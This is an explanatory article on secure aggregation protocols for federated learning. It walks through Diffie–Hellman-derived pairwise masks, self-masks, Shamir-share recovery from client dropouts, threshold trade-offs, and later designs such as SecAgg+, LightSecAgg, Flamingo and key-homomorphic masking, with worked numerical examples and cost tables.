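Diffie–Hellman key agreement, a method from 1976, solves this problem. Everyone knows a prime number and a base, say 101 and 2. The clients then proceed as follows:

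1. Client 1 picks a secret number, 7, and calculates 2⁷ = 128, which is 27 modulo 101. Client 2 picks 10 and calculates 2¹⁰ = 1,024, which is 14.
2. They send the results, their public keys, to the server, which passes 27 on to client 2 and 14 to client 1.
3. Client 1 raises 14 to the power of 7, and client 2 raises 27 to the power of 10. Both get 6 modulo 101, because both have calculated 2⁷⁰.

The server has the public keys 27 and 14 but neither exponent. Multiplying the keys gives it 2¹⁷, not 2⁷⁰. With numbers this small, it could try every exponent until it found the one that gives 27. With primes of many hundreds of digits, no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer find the exponent in a practical amount of time.

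A client needs only one public key for all its masks, since it can combine its secret number with every other client's public key. The server sends everyone the full list of public keys, and 1,024 clients can calculate 523,776 different seeds from 1,024 keys. The 2017 prototype used a version of Diffie–Hellman that replaces powers with points on an elliptic curve called P-256. The clients run the agreed value through a hash function, which scrambles it into random-looking bits that can serve as a seed.

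Diffie–Hellman protects the seeds from a curious server, which passes on the public keys it receives. A malicious server could substitute its own public keys and agree on a seed with each client separately, and Diffie–Hellman alone doesn't reveal the substitution.

### Stretching a seed into a mask

Both clients expand their shared seed into a mask with a pseudorandom generator. The generator always produces the same list of numbers from the same seed, so the clients get the same mask without sending it. Anyone who doesn't know the seed must be practically unable to tell the list from truly random numbers.

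The prototype used AES, a standard cipher, to expand each seed into a mask. The client encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on with the seed as the key and joins the results. Each encryption yields 128 bits, so a mask with about a million 26-bit entries takes roughly 213,000 encryptions. The client repeats this for every other client in the round and adds or subtracts each mask as it goes.

The masks have to be new in every round, like the random coefficients in Shamir's scheme, so the clients in the EEG study generate new key pairs each time.

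### What now depends on unproven assumptions

With truly random masks, even a server with unlimited computing power learns only the sum. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016), an earlier and shorter version of the work, calls this perfect privacy. This guarantee is as strong as the one for t − 1 shares in Shamir's scheme.

Seeds weaken the guarantee. A server with unlimited computing power could work out a client's secret number from its public key, calculate all the client's masks, and subtract them from its message. The privacy of the updates therefore depends on two assumptions about what attackers can do in practice:

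- Someone who knows only the two public keys can't distinguish the agreed seed from a random one (the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption).
- Someone who doesn't know the seed can't distinguish the generator's output from random numbers.

The security proof first replaces the agreed seeds with random ones, a change no realistic attacker could notice under the first assumption. It then replaces the stretched masks with truly random ones, which no realistic attacker could notice under the second assumption. The lemma then applies. The sum is correct even if the assumptions fail, because the masks still cancel.

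Clients can do without the assumptions, but they then need much more shared randomness. *The Capacity of Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2026) describes a scheme for N clients, up to T of whom may collude, in which each pair shares a random list 2/(N − T) times as long as the update. With 100 clients, 50 possible colluders and a 4 MB update, each pair needs 160 KB, and each client needs about 16 MB in total. The paper notes that clients could in practice establish these lists with Diffie–Hellman, but this would bring back the assumption that the scheme avoids.

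#### Doubts about P-256

The Diffie–Hellman assumption has become less certain for some elliptic curves. On 2 December 2026, US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use (Matishak and Martin, 2026). The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA did not name the affected systems, according to *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026).

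The public wording of the NSA's advisory fits two readings. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concludes that 256-bit curves, including P-256, are probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. Valsorda infers this because the NSA told operators to look for every elliptic curve in their key exchanges except two larger ones, but did not list RSA, another widely used method. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less convinced, because the NSA's earlier guidance already specified RSA and one of the larger curves, so they would probably appear in the new advisory with or without an attack.

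For federated learning, the main concern is recorded traffic. According to the 2016 version, an intruder who takes over the server after the key exchange gains nothing, even from a complete log of all messages. This is true only while Diffie–Hellman remains secure. If someone later finds a practical attack on the elliptic curve, a server that has kept the public keys and masked messages could unmask every client's old update and then try gradient inversion on it.

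Clients could switch to ML-KEM, a newer standard meant to resist quantum computers as well. Valsorda sees no sign of new problems with it. However, ML-KEM doesn't let two clients calculate a common seed from their public keys alone, so one client in each pair has to send the other an extra message. This increases traffic when every pair needs a seed.

### How much traffic remains

For a round with n clients and an update with m entries, Bonawitz and colleagues put each client's traffic, in bits, at

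256 × (7n − 4) + m × log₂ R

The first term covers 2n public keys and 5n − 4 shares, which clients need to handle disconnections. The second term covers the masked update, with log₂ R rounded up to a whole number of bits.

With 1,024 clients and updates of 2²⁰ (about a million) 16-bit entries, each client uploads 2.1 MB in plain federated learning. The masked update takes 3.4 MB, and the keys and shares add 0.23 MB, for a total of 1.73 times the plain upload. With Shamir's scheme, each client would upload about 3.5 GB for the same sum.

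Most of the increase comes from making room for the sum, which takes 26 bits per entry instead of 16. The number of clients affects both terms, but the keys and shares matter less when the update is long:

| Clients | Entries in the update | Masked update, relative to plain | Keys and shares, relative to plain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | about 1 million | 1.625 | 0.109 | 1.73 |
| 16,384 | about 1 million | 1.875 | 1.750 | 3.62 |
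| 16,384 | about 17 million | 1.875 | 0.109 | 1.98 |

The lower traffic requires more computation from the clients, because each of them has to expand a seed for every other client. In a test with 1,000 clients and 100,000 entries, a client program on a workstation took 1.7 seconds, including 1.4 seconds for the masking step. Masking time grows in proportion to the length of the update, so a million entries would take roughly 14 seconds, and probably longer on a phone from that time.

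*DisAgg* (2026) calls this the first practical protocol for secure aggregation, in which the server gets the sum of the updates and nothing else about them. The method is also used outside machine learning. *Privacy-Preserving Coordinated Operation of Multi-Player Industrial Network Using Secure Aggregation* (2026) uses pairwise masks so that industrial plants can coordinate their operations without showing the coordinator their individual figures.

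### One missing message

Most of the construction already existed for electricity meters. A smart meter reports a household's consumption every few minutes, which can reveal when people are at home and which appliances they use, but the supplier mainly needs the total for a neighbourhood. In *DREAM* (Acs and Castelluccia, 2012), the supplier passes Diffie–Hellman public keys between the meters, which can't communicate directly. Two meters that share a key derive a new "dummy key" from it for each report, which one meter adds to its reading and the other subtracts.

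For each report, a meter exchanges masks with only some of the other meters in its neighbourhood. Each pair feeds its shared key and a public number into a pseudorandom function, and the result determines whether the two are partners for that report. Both meters get the same result without exchanging a message, and the supplier can't tell which meters are partners. Even with 1,000 partners, a meter would need to store only 16 KB of keys.

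Acs and Castelluccia also describe the method's main weakness. If a meter fails to report, the dummy keys it shares with its partners don't cancel, so the supplier can't recover the total.

The same happens in the example if client 3 disconnects after agreeing on its masks. The server receives 16 and 90, which add up to 6 modulo 100, although the updates of clients 1 and 2 add up to 17. The difference comes from the two masks, 71 and 18, that client 3 would have subtracted. In a real update, every entry would be wrong in this way, so the server would get random-looking numbers that are useless for training. If each phone has a 5% chance of disconnecting, only about one in 170 rounds with 100 phones would produce a usable sum.

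## What happens when a device disconnects?

When client 3 disconnects, the server can correct the total from 6 to 17 by subtracting client 3's two masks (6 − 71 − 18 = −83, which is 17 modulo 100). But it must first find those masks, and it can no longer reach client 3.

### Rebuilding the missing client's key

The server could ask the other clients for the seeds. Client 1 knows the seed for the mask 71, and client 2 knows the seed for the mask 18. But either could also disconnect before replying.

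Suppose five out of 100 clients have disconnected, and the server asks the other 95 for the seeds they share with those five. If client 40 doesn't reply, its message still contains masks that the server can't remove. The server has to leave out client 40's update and ask the remaining 94 clients for the seeds they share with client 40. If another client disconnects during that request, the server has to make another one. Bonawitz and colleagues note that this could take as many rounds as there are clients.

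Their protocol prepares for disconnections by having each client split its secret key (the secret number it uses for Diffie–Hellman) into Shamir shares and give one to every other client before masking its update. If client 3 disconnects and the threshold is 2, the server can rebuild client 3's key from the shares held by clients 1 and 2. It combines that key with the public keys of clients 1 and 2, which it already has, to calculate both seeds and both masks. Any t clients can provide the shares, so the server can still rebuild the key if a few more clients disconnect.

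Sharing the key also takes little traffic, because a single 256-bit key replaces all of a client's pairwise masks, however many there are and however long the update is. In the 2016 version, Bonawitz and colleagues start from a simpler protocol in which clients split every mask into shares, which would take even more traffic than sharing the updates themselves.

### A message that arrives late

Once the server has rebuilt client 3's masks, they no longer protect client 3's update. Suppose client 3 only had a slow connection, and its message, 20, arrives late. The server can add the 89 it has just worked out and get 109, or 9 modulo 100, which is the update.

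This can happen even when the server follows the protocol. The server waits a reasonable time, asks for the shares as required, and then receives a delayed message. So this version of the protocol isn't safe even against a curious server. The survey *SoK* (2026) points out that a malicious server could also cause the problem on purpose by marking a client as missing.

In *Fundamental Limits of Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation with User Dropouts in Federated Learning*, Zhu, Wan and Caire (2026) define security assuming that the server eventually sees every message the clients produce, including those that miss the deadline.

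### Adding a self-mask

To protect late messages, each client adds a second random mask, called a self-mask, which it doesn't share with a partner. If client 3's self-mask is 33, it sends 53 instead of 20. When this message arrives late, the server adds 89 and gets 142, or 42 modulo 100. This is client 3's update plus its self-mask (9 + 33), so the server can't recover the update without the self-mask.

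Nobody knows in advance which messages will be late, so every client needs a self-mask:

| | Update | Pairwise masks | Self-mask | Message to the server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client 1 | 5 | + 40 + 71 | + 25 | 41 |
| Client 2 | 12 | − 40 + 18 | + 60 | 50 |
| Client 3 | 9 | − 71 − 18 | + 33 | 53 |

Self-masks don't cancel, so the server has to subtract them. To let it do so, each client generates its self-mask from a seed and gives the other clients shares of the seed along with the shares of its key.

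If all three messages arrive, they add up to 144, or 44 modulo 100. The server rebuilds the three self-masks, which add up to 118, and subtracts them to get −74, or 26 modulo 100, the correct sum. If client 3's message is missing, the other two add up to 91. The server subtracts the self-masks of clients 1 and 2 (85) and client 3's pairwise masks (89), which gives −83, or 17.

The protection depends on the other clients never revealing both their shares of a client's key and their shares of its self-mask seed. They reveal the key shares if the client's message is missing and the seed shares if it has arrived. If they revealed both for client 3, the server could calculate 53 + 89 − 33 = 109 and would again have the update, 9.

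This rule also protects client 1, even though the server knows its self-mask and the mask it shares with client 3. Subtracting these two masks, 25 and 71, from client 1's message gives −55, or 45, which is its update of 5 plus the mask of 40 that it shares with client 2. The server never receives enough shares to rebuild either client's key, so it can't remove this last mask.

Acs and Castelluccia's protocol for electricity meters already had self-masks and a recovery step. The supplier tells the remaining meters which ones are missing, and each replies with the sum of its self-mask and the masks it shares with the missing meters. Bonawitz and colleagues call this step brittle. If another meter disconnects before replying, the protocol can't continue, and repeating the step could reveal self-masks and then readings. Each reply is also as long as the original message, which hardly matters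 for one meter reading but would nearly double the traffic for a model update.

### The protocol round by round

The 2017 protocol combines these parts in four rounds of messages, and a version that protects against malicious servers adds a fifth. In each round, the server waits for a set time, treats every client that hasn't answered as a dropout, and stops the protocol if fewer than t clients remain.

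1. Each client creates two key pairs, one for agreeing on masks and one for encrypting messages to other clients, and sends both public keys to the server. The server passes the full list on to everyone. A client that disconnects before sending its keys causes no extra work, because the others don't yet depend on it.
2. Each client picks a seed for its self-mask and splits the seed and its secret masking key into shares. It encrypts one share of each for every other client and sends them through the server. If a client disconnects before sending its shares, the others receive nothing from it and leave it out of their masks. The only loss is one potential share-holder.
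3. Each client masks its update and sends it to the server. A client that disconnects before sending it causes the most work. The sum doesn't include its update, but the other clients' messages already contain its masks, so the server has to rebuild its key and remove them.
4. The server tells the remaining clients whose messages have arrived, and they send it the shares it needs. A client that disconnects now does no harm if at least t others reply, and the sum still includes its update. If fewer than t reply, the server can't remove the masks and loses the whole round.

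For example, suppose the threshold is 67. All 100 clients send public keys, 98 send shares, 90 send masked updates, and 85 answer the last request. The server gets the sum of all 90 updates, including those of the five clients that disconnected at the end. To compute it, the server rebuilds the keys of the eight clients that sent shares but no update, and the self-mask seeds of the 90 that sent updates. Each reply in the last round contains 98 shares of 256 bits, or about 3 KB in total, however long the update is.

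Clients use a separate key pair for encryption because the server relays all the encrypted shares and could keep copies. If they used the same key for masks and encryption, rebuilding a missing client's key would let the server decrypt the shares that client had sent, including those of its self-mask seed. The server could then unmask that client's update if it arrived late.

### What a curious server can learn

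Bonawitz and colleagues prove that this protocol protects clients against a curious server that colludes with fewer than t clients. Besides their own updates, the colluders learn only the sum of the other updates that arrived in time. If fewer than t clients send masked updates, the colluders learn nothing about the others' updates. The theorem holds no matter which clients disconnect or when. It relies on the assumptions about Diffie–Hellman and the pseudorandom generator, and on secure encryption of the shares.

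The proof uses a technique called simulation. A program called the simulator receives only what the colluders may know, which is their own updates, the sum of the other clients' updates, and who disconnected when. It must then produce a fake record of everything the colluders would see during the protocol, including the public keys, the encrypted shares, the masked updates and the replies. If no practical test can distinguish the fake record from a real one, the colluders can't learn anything more from the real record, because they could have run the simulator themselves.

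In the example, client 3's message is late and the sum is 17. The simulator can invent updates for clients 1 and 2 that add up to 17, such as 3 and 14, and use any number for client 3. To show that such a record is convincing, Bonawitz and colleagues start with a real one and change it step by step until it no longer depends on the real updates. Slightly simplified, the steps are:

1. Replace the encrypted shares that honest clients send one another with encrypted zeros. The colluders can't decrypt these messages, so they don't notice.
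2. Replace the colluders' shares of client 3's self-mask seed with shares of zero. They hold fewer than t of them, and so few shares look the same whatever the secret is.
3. Replace client 3's self-mask with truly random numbers. Its message is now random too and no longer depends on its update.
4. Replace the colluders' shares of the keys of clients 1 and 2 in the same way, and then replace the mask these two clients share with random numbers. As with the original pairwise masks, their messages now depend only on the sum of their updates.

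The second and fourth steps show why the protocol needs both the threshold and the rule about shares. If t clients colluded, or if honest clients revealed both types of share, the colluders could rebuild the real secrets and spot the fakes.

Clients that collude without the server learn nothing about other clients' updates, whatever the threshold. They may hold enough shares to rebuild another client's key, but only the server receives the masked updates.

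### Choosing the threshold

A lower threshold allows more dropouts, and a higher one protects against more colluders. With n clients, the protocol still works if n − t of them disappear, and t − 1 can collude without being able to rebuild anyone's secrets. These two numbers always add up to n − 1. For 100 clients, some possible choices are:

| Threshold | Dropouts the protocol can tolerate | Colluders who can't rebuild a secret | Fewest other clients in the sum if 33 collude |
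|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 66 | 33 | 1 |
| 51 | 49 | 50 | 18 |
| 67 | 33 | 66 | 34 |
| 91 | 9 | 90 | 58 |

The last column matters because the theorem doesn't protect the sum itself. With a threshold of 34, the server could end up with the sum of updates from 33 colluders and one other client. The colluders could then subtract their own updates to find that client's update.

Bonawitz and colleagues recommend a threshold of more than half the clients if the server acts alone, and more than two thirds if up to a third of the clients may collude with it. These thresholds also protect against a server that lies about dropouts, if the protocol includes the additional checks for that case.

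Very high thresholds make the protocol unreliable. If each of 100 phones has a 10% chance of disconnecting, independently of the others, more than half of all rounds would fail with a threshold of 91, but fewer than one in a billion would fail with a threshold of 67. Real disconnections are less independent, since a network outage can disconnect many phones at once.

Developers can also set a minimum number of clients separately from the threshold. Li, Beutel and colleagues did this when they added a related protocol to Flower, an open-source framework (*Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning in Flower*, 2022). If too few clients are left, both the server and the clients stop the protocol.

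#### Why no protocol can avoid the trade-off

Zhu and colleagues prove that the trade-off isn't specific to Shamir's scheme. If T of N clients may collude with the server, no protocol in their model can tolerate more than N − T − 1 dropouts while the server removes the masks. With 100 clients and 50 colluders, the limit is 49, which the 2017 protocol reaches with a threshold of 51.

If any 50 clients were enough to help the server remove the masks, 50 colluders could do this by themselves, just as any t share-holders can rebuild a secret. They could calculate the sum for any group of clients, even a group of one.

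Zhu and colleagues also show that the last round is necessary even when every client stays connected. Without self-masks, the pairwise masks would cancel once all three messages arrived, and the server would need the clients' help only after a disconnection. But suppose the server has already recovered the sum of 17 without client 3, and client 3's message then arrives late. The server could now use the three messages to calculate the total of 26, subtract 17, and learn that client 3's update was 9.

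The extra messages are necessary even if the clients use truly random masks instead of seeds, and they are then much longer. With 100 clients, 50 possible colluders and no dropouts, the total traffic in the last round is at least the size of two full updates. For a 4 MB update, that is about 80 KB per client, compared with about 3 KB for the shares of keys and seeds.

### Why dropouts slow the server down

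Bonawitz and colleagues timed their prototype with updates of 100,000 entries, running the server on a single processor core. They simulated the worst case, in which the missing clients disconnect after sending their shares but before sending their masked updates. The table also shows how many masks the server has to generate and remove in each case:

| Clients | Dropouts | Masks to remove | Server's computing time |
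|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0% | 500 | 2 seconds |
| 500 | 10% | 22,950 | 62 seconds |
| 500 | 30% | 52,850 | 143 seconds |
| 1,000 | 0% | 1,000 | 5 seconds |
| 1,000 | 10% | 90,900 | 181 seconds |
| 1,000 | 30% | 210,700 | 414 seconds |

The server expands one seed for each client that stays, for its self-mask, but for each client that drops out it must expand a seed for every remaining client, because each of their messages contains a mask shared with the missing client. If 50 of 500 clients drop out, the server must expand seeds for 50 × 450 = 22,500 pairwise masks, in addition to 450 self-masks.

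The measured times fit this count well. In all three tests with 500 clients, the last round took between 2.5 and 2.7 milliseconds per mask. At that rate, each additional dropout adds about 1.2 seconds to the server's last round, whereas a client that stays adds less than 3 milliseconds.

Rebuilding the secrets takes very little time by comparison. The same clients reply for every secret, so the server can calculate one set of factors for combining Shamir shares and use it for all the keys and seeds.

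The time also grows with the length of the update. With a million entries, 500 clients and 10% dropouts, the same program would need about ten minutes. A real server could shorten this by generating masks on many processors at once and using a faster pseudorandom generator. The clients' computing time, about 0.8 seconds with 500 clients, hardly depends on dropouts.

Network delays add to this. In a separate test, Bonawitz and colleagues ran the server and clients in data centres that were far apart. The server needed 15 seconds from start to finish for 500 clients and 28 seconds for 1,000, with fewer than 1% of clients failing.

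Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) point out in *Efficient Dropout-resilient Aggregation for Privacy-preserving Machine Learning* that malicious clients could also disconnect on purpose to slow the system down. With 1,000 clients, an attacker who controlled 100 of them could increase the server's computing time from 5 seconds to 3 minutes.

### How often phones disconnect

*Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes Google's system for Android phones, which then had about 10 million active devices a day. On average, between 6% and 10% of the phones in a round dropped out because of computing errors or network failures, or because they no longer met the conditions for taking part. Dropouts were more common during the day, when people were using their phones. To make up for the losses, the server usually invited 30% more phones than it needed.

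The problem looks much bigger in the logs for one group of phones, but many of the results lost there were probably lost because the server invited more phones than it needed. Of about 1.5 million training sessions, 75% ended with a successful upload, and the phone interrupted another 2%. In another 22%, the phone finished training but reported after the server had stopped accepting results. *Robust Federated Learning Under Real-World Client Churn* (Garg, Lee and colleagues, 2026) lists these late results among the difficulties of real systems. But if a server invites 130 phones and stops after 100 have reported, 23% are left over even if nothing goes wrong.

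Secure aggregation counts a phone as a dropout if it has sent its shares but doesn't upload its masked update in time, whatever the reason for the delay. Its message may still arrive later. If most of the late phones dropped out this way, the server's workload would be closer to the 30% rows of the table than to the 10% rows. The actual workload is probably lower, because Google's system runs the protocol only when phones report their results. A phone that fails during training may never share its keys.

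The server's work grows roughly with the square of the number of clients, so in practice Google could run the protocol on only hundreds of phones at a time. For larger rounds, the system split the phones into groups, ran the protocol separately in each, and then added the groups' sums without further protection, so the server saw each group's sum.

Figures from other companies are harder to compare. *A Robust Federated Learning Framework for Undependable Devices at Scale* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that 30–40% of the devices in a system run by the phone maker OPPO were "undependable", meaning that they often failed to meet the usual conditions for taking part and that training on them was likely to stop halfway. This figure counts unreliable devices rather than disconnections in a given round, but Wang and colleagues say that a considerable number did fail to upload their results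 each time. Garg and colleagues cite data from several systems in which, on average, only 15% to 50% of devices were available. Most of the others never start a round, so they don't cause dropouts. But a phone is often available for only about as long as a round lasts, which makes it more likely to disconnect halfway through.

Even when the server recovers the sum correctly, the model lacks the updates that the missing devices would have contributed. Wang and colleagues simulated this with 250 devices, each holding CIFAR-10 photos from only two of the ten classes. When 30% of the devices were unreliable, the model's accuracy after 500 rounds was more than 8% lower than with fully reliable devices, and reaching a fixed accuracy took over 40% more communication. The model did worst on the classes that appeared least often in training. Secret sharing can't prevent this, because it only lets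 the server remove the missing devices' masks, not recover updates that never arrived.

The server decides how long to wait for devices, and a longer time limit means fewer dropouts, as *Flamingo* (2023) notes. In the test with 500 clients, each dropout added about 1.2 seconds of computing, so waiting ten more seconds would have saved time overall if it had allowed at least nine more clients to finish.

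## How have later protocols reduced the cost of disconnections?

If 50 of 500 clients disconnect, the server in the 2017 protocol has to generate 22,950 masks, although it only needs their total. It can't calculate the total directly because an ordinary pseudorandom generator isn't additive. Suppose the seed 3 produces the mask 40 and the seed 4 produces the mask 71. The seed 7 then produces a number unrelated to 111, the sum of the two masks. Clients could add up their shares of the seeds, but the server would only recover the sum of the seeds, which doesn't produce the sum of the masks. It therefore has to rebuild and expand every seed separately.

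Some later protocols reduce the work of handling disconnections by giving each client fewer masks. Others make the masks or keys additive, so the share-holders can add their shares and the server rebuilds only one total. Several designs also leave the recovery to a small committee, which lets most clients disconnect after sending a single message.

### Fewer partners for each client

In 2020, Bell, Bonawitz and colleagues published SecAgg+, which keeps the pairwise masks and self-masks of the 2017 protocol but gives each client only a limited number of partners. *Flamingo* describes the version for a curious server:

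1. Each client sends its public key to the server and picks a fixed number of other clients at random. Two clients become neighbours if either picked the other.
2. The server tells each client who its neighbours are and passes on their public keys.
3. Each client splits its secret key and its self-mask seed into shares and gives one share of each to every neighbour.
4. Each client adds its self-mask and one pairwise mask per neighbour to its update and sends the result to the server.
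5. The server announces which clients are missing. Their neighbours send shares of the missing clients' keys, and all the other clients' neighbours send shares of the self-mask seeds.

The masks still cancel, and as in Chaum's protocol, not every pair needs a common secret.

Suppose 1,000 clients have 100 neighbours each, and 100 clients drop out, spread evenly over the neighbourhoods. The server has to generate about 9,000 pairwise masks (100 dropped clients × 90 surviving neighbours) and 900 self-masks, or about 9,900 in total. The 2017 protocol would need 90,900. The advantage grows in larger rounds, because the number of neighbours only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of clients.

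The drawback is that each client now depends on its own neighbourhood. If the threshold is 60 and 41 of a client's 100 neighbours disconnect, the server can't rebuild that client's secrets. One leftover mask ruins the sum, even if nearly all of the other clients are still online. Conversely, 60 colluding neighbours could help the server unmask the client. Random selection makes both cases unlikely if the neighbourhoods are large enough. But every client still has to stay online until the end of the round, and the server still expands the seeds one by one.

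### Sharing the masks instead of the seeds

LightSecAgg, which Jinhyun So and colleagues published in 2022, makes the masks additive. Each client draws one random mask and splits it into shares for the other clients. It then adds the mask to its update and sends the result to the server.

Suppose three clients have the updates 5, 12 and 9 and the masks 40, 71 and 18. They use a threshold of 2 and calculate modulo 101:

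| | Holder 1 | Holder 2 | Holder 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client 1's mask, 40 + 3x | 43 | 46 | 49 |
| Client 2's mask, 71 + 8x | 79 | 87 | 95 |
| Client 3's mask, 18 + 5x | 23 | 28 | 33 |

Client 3 disconnects before sending its masked update. The server receives 45 and 83, which add up to 27. It asks the holders to add up only their shares of the first two masks. Holder 1 returns 43 + 79 = 21, and holder 2 returns 46 + 87 = 32. The server uses these two points to compute the total mask, 2 × 21 − 32 = 10, and subtracts it from 27 to get 17, the correct sum.

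Here the server rebuilds one mask no matter how many clients are missing, and the clients don't need separate self-masks. If client 3's message arrives late, it is still protected because nobody has revealed anything about its mask, 18.

Sharing whole masks would normally take as much traffic as sharing whole updates, about 400 MB per client for 100 clients and a 4 MB update. LightSecAgg reduces this with a form of packed sharing. If the clients want protection against 50 colluders and expect at least 70 clients to stay, they can cut each mask into 20 pieces and hide them all in one polynomial. Each share is then 200 KB, and a client uploads about 20 MB of shares. That is still five times the size of the update, but the masks don't depend on the training data, so clients can exchange the shares before they finish training. If more than 30 clients disappear before the last step, the server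 can't recover the sum.

### The least traffic possible

The last step of LightSecAgg is already as short as it can be for this number of dropouts, at least with truly random masks. Zhao and Sun worked out the minimum traffic for protocols of this kind. Suppose there are N clients, T of them may collude with the server, and S are missing when the server asks for help with the masks. Each remaining client then has to send at least

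1 / (N − S − T)

of the length of an update. With 100 clients, 50 colluders and 30 dropouts, this is one twentieth, or 200 KB of a 4 MB update.

Zhao and Sun assumed that the designers choose a maximum number of dropouts in advance and calculated the traffic for that worst case. In their extension from October 2026, Zhu and colleagues let the traffic depend on how many clients actually disappear. Their worked example has five clients, two of whom may collude. For an update of 4 MB, the minimum is:

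| Clients missing in the last step | Each remaining client sends | All remaining clients together |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 MB | 6.67 MB |
| 1 | 2 MB | 8 MB |
| 2 | 4 MB | 12 MB |

An older scheme built to survive two dropouts would have every client send 4 MB even if nobody was missing. In the new scheme, each client splits its information into parts of 1.33, 0.67 and 2 MB. If all five clients respond, the server needs only the first part from each. If one is missing, it also collects the second part, and if two are missing, it collects all three.

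This flexibility requires each client to send every other client as much data as a full update before the round. Each client sends 16 MB in total in this example, and would send 396 MB if there were 100 clients. Zhu and colleagues prove that any scheme covering all these cases needs at least about half as much.

In some networks, relays such as servers at the edge of a mobile network collect the clients' messages. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fundamental Limits of Hierarchical Secure Aggregation*, prove that secure aggregation in such a network is possible only if the number of clients guaranteed to remain is larger than the number of colluders. For instance, if at least eight relays with eight clients each always remain, the system can withstand up to 63 colluders. With 40 colluders, each relay has to send a message at least a third as long as an update in the last step.

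None of these limits apply to protocols that rely on computational assumptions, because their clients can replace long masks with short seeds or keys.

### Reusing keys from one round to the next

Training usually takes hundreds or thousands of rounds, and clients in the 2017 protocol and SecAgg+ have to exchange new keys and shares every round. They can't reuse their old keys because the server rebuilds the secret key of every client that disconnects. If the client used that key again, the server could calculate its pairwise masks in the next round.

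*Secure Multiplicative Aggregation and Key-Reuse Optimization* (Cai, Liang and colleagues, 2026) adds a one-time key for each aggregation, so the server never rebuilds the long-term key. With 100 clients and updates of 100 KB, this reduced the clients' computing time over ten aggregations by a factor of about 2.5. The server's computing time fell by a factor of only 1.2, and traffic hardly changed.

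*Flamingo* goes further and also removes most of the waiting. It relies on a small committee of randomly chosen clients, the decryptors. At the start of training, the first committee creates a key pair for encryption. Everyone knows the public key, but the secret key exists only as shares, one for each decryptor. Clients also publish long-term public keys, from which each pair can calculate a common secret. Every training round then works as follows:

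1. Each client works out who its neighbours are from a random number that everyone knows. It combines the secret it shares with each neighbour with the round number to get a new seed.
2. The client sends a single message, which contains its masked update, shares of its self-mask seed for the decryptors, and the pairwise seeds, encrypted with the committee's public key. It can then disconnect.
3. The server tells the decryptors which clients are missing. They jointly decrypt the seeds that the remaining clients share with the missing ones, and they send shares of the remaining clients' self-mask seeds.
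4. The decryptors pass on new shares of the same secret key to the next committee.

The server learns only seeds for the current round, so clients can use their long-term keys again.

The protocol also tolerates missing decryptors, as long as the missing and corrupt ones together make up less than a third of the committee. In a committee of 61, for example, that allows 20. The handover to the next committee may be a weak point. *Chu-ko-nu* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2024) argues that it succeeds only with a certain probability because clients can come and go as they like, although the paper is presenting a competing design. *RLSA-PFL* (Sultan, Bo and colleagues, 2025) points out that the server also has to know all the participating clients before training starts, so new ones can't join later.

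*Flamingo* computed ten sums in a row three times as fast as SecAgg+, including the initial setup. Training a neural network on handwritten characters took about 40 minutes instead of 3.5 hours. The speedup comes mainly from contacting clients less often, since the server still expands as many seeds as in SecAgg+ with the same neighbours. Clients that need to respond only once are also less likely to drop out, so each sum includes more of them.

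### The risk of reusing a mask

MicroSecAgg, a protocol from 2024, saves even more setup. Each client chooses a secret number r once, gives the other clients shares of it, and uses it as its mask in every round. *Uncovering Attacks and Defenses in Secure Aggregation for Federated Deep Learning* (Zhang, Behnia and colleagues, 2024) describes this reuse as a serious flaw. As with reused coefficients in Shamir's scheme, anyone who sees a client's masked values from two rounds can subtract one from the other and learn how the client's update has changed. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could use gradient inversion on this difference.

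However, MicroSecAgg clients send their masked values only as exponents. A client with the masked value 45 sends a public base raised to the 45th power, and the base changes every round. The attacker would have to work out the exponent first, and Zhang and colleagues assume that it can. But finding the exponent is the same kind of problem that protects Diffie–Hellman keys, and anyone who could solve it could also break the 2017 protocol. The attack therefore doesn't show that a realistic server could read clients' updates in MicroSecAgg.

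It does show what the protocol would lose if this one layer of protection failed. A developer who left out the powers to save computing time would make the constant mask a practical weakness. Leaving them out could be tempting because they also limit what the protocol can do. To obtain the sum, the server has to find an exponent, which is feasible only for small numbers, up to about 20 bits in two of the three versions.

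Zhang and colleagues recommend generating a new mask each round from the constant secret and the round number. *Flamingo* already does this with its seeds. In MicroSecAgg, though, an ordinary pseudorandom function would remove the additive property that lets clients add up their shares. The protocol would need an additive function that produces a new mask each round.

### Keys that can be added

Such functions exist. A pseudorandom function F is key-homomorphic if the sum of two keys produces the sum of their masks:

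F(k₁ + k₂) = F(k₁) + F(k₂)

A protocol based on such a function needs only three steps in each round:

1. Each client picks a new short key, uses it to generate a mask as long as its update, and sends the masked update to the server. It also provides a share of the key for each member of a committee.
2. The server tells the committee which masked updates have arrived. Each member adds up its shares of those clients' keys and returns the total.
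3. The server rebuilds the sum of the keys, generates one mask from it, and removes this mask from the sum of the updates.

A client that disconnects before sending its message causes no extra work, because the others' masks don't depend on it. A message that arrives late stays masked, because the committee has not included that client's key in the total. But the committee must answer only one request per round. If it returned a total that included client 3's key and then the same total without it, the server could subtract the two to get the key.

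#### Rounding errors

The practical versions of these functions are only approximately additive because they multiply the key by public random numbers and then drop the last digits of the result.

Suppose the public number is 637, all products are modulo 10,000, and the function drops the last digit. The key 15 gives 9,555 and therefore the mask 955. The key 24 gives 15,288, which is 5,288 modulo 10,000, and therefore the mask 528. These masks add up to 1,483, or 483 modulo 1,000. The sum of the keys, 39, gives 24,843, which is 4,843 modulo 10,000, and therefore the mask 484. This differs by 1 from the sum of the masks because the dropped digits, 5 and 8, add up to more than 10.

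Without the rounding, someone who knew enough entries of a client's update, for instance because they were zero, could calculate the corresponding mask entries and solve ordinary equations for the key. With rounding and keys of thousands of numbers, no known method can recover the key in a practical amount of time. The assumption that no such method exists is called learning with rounding.

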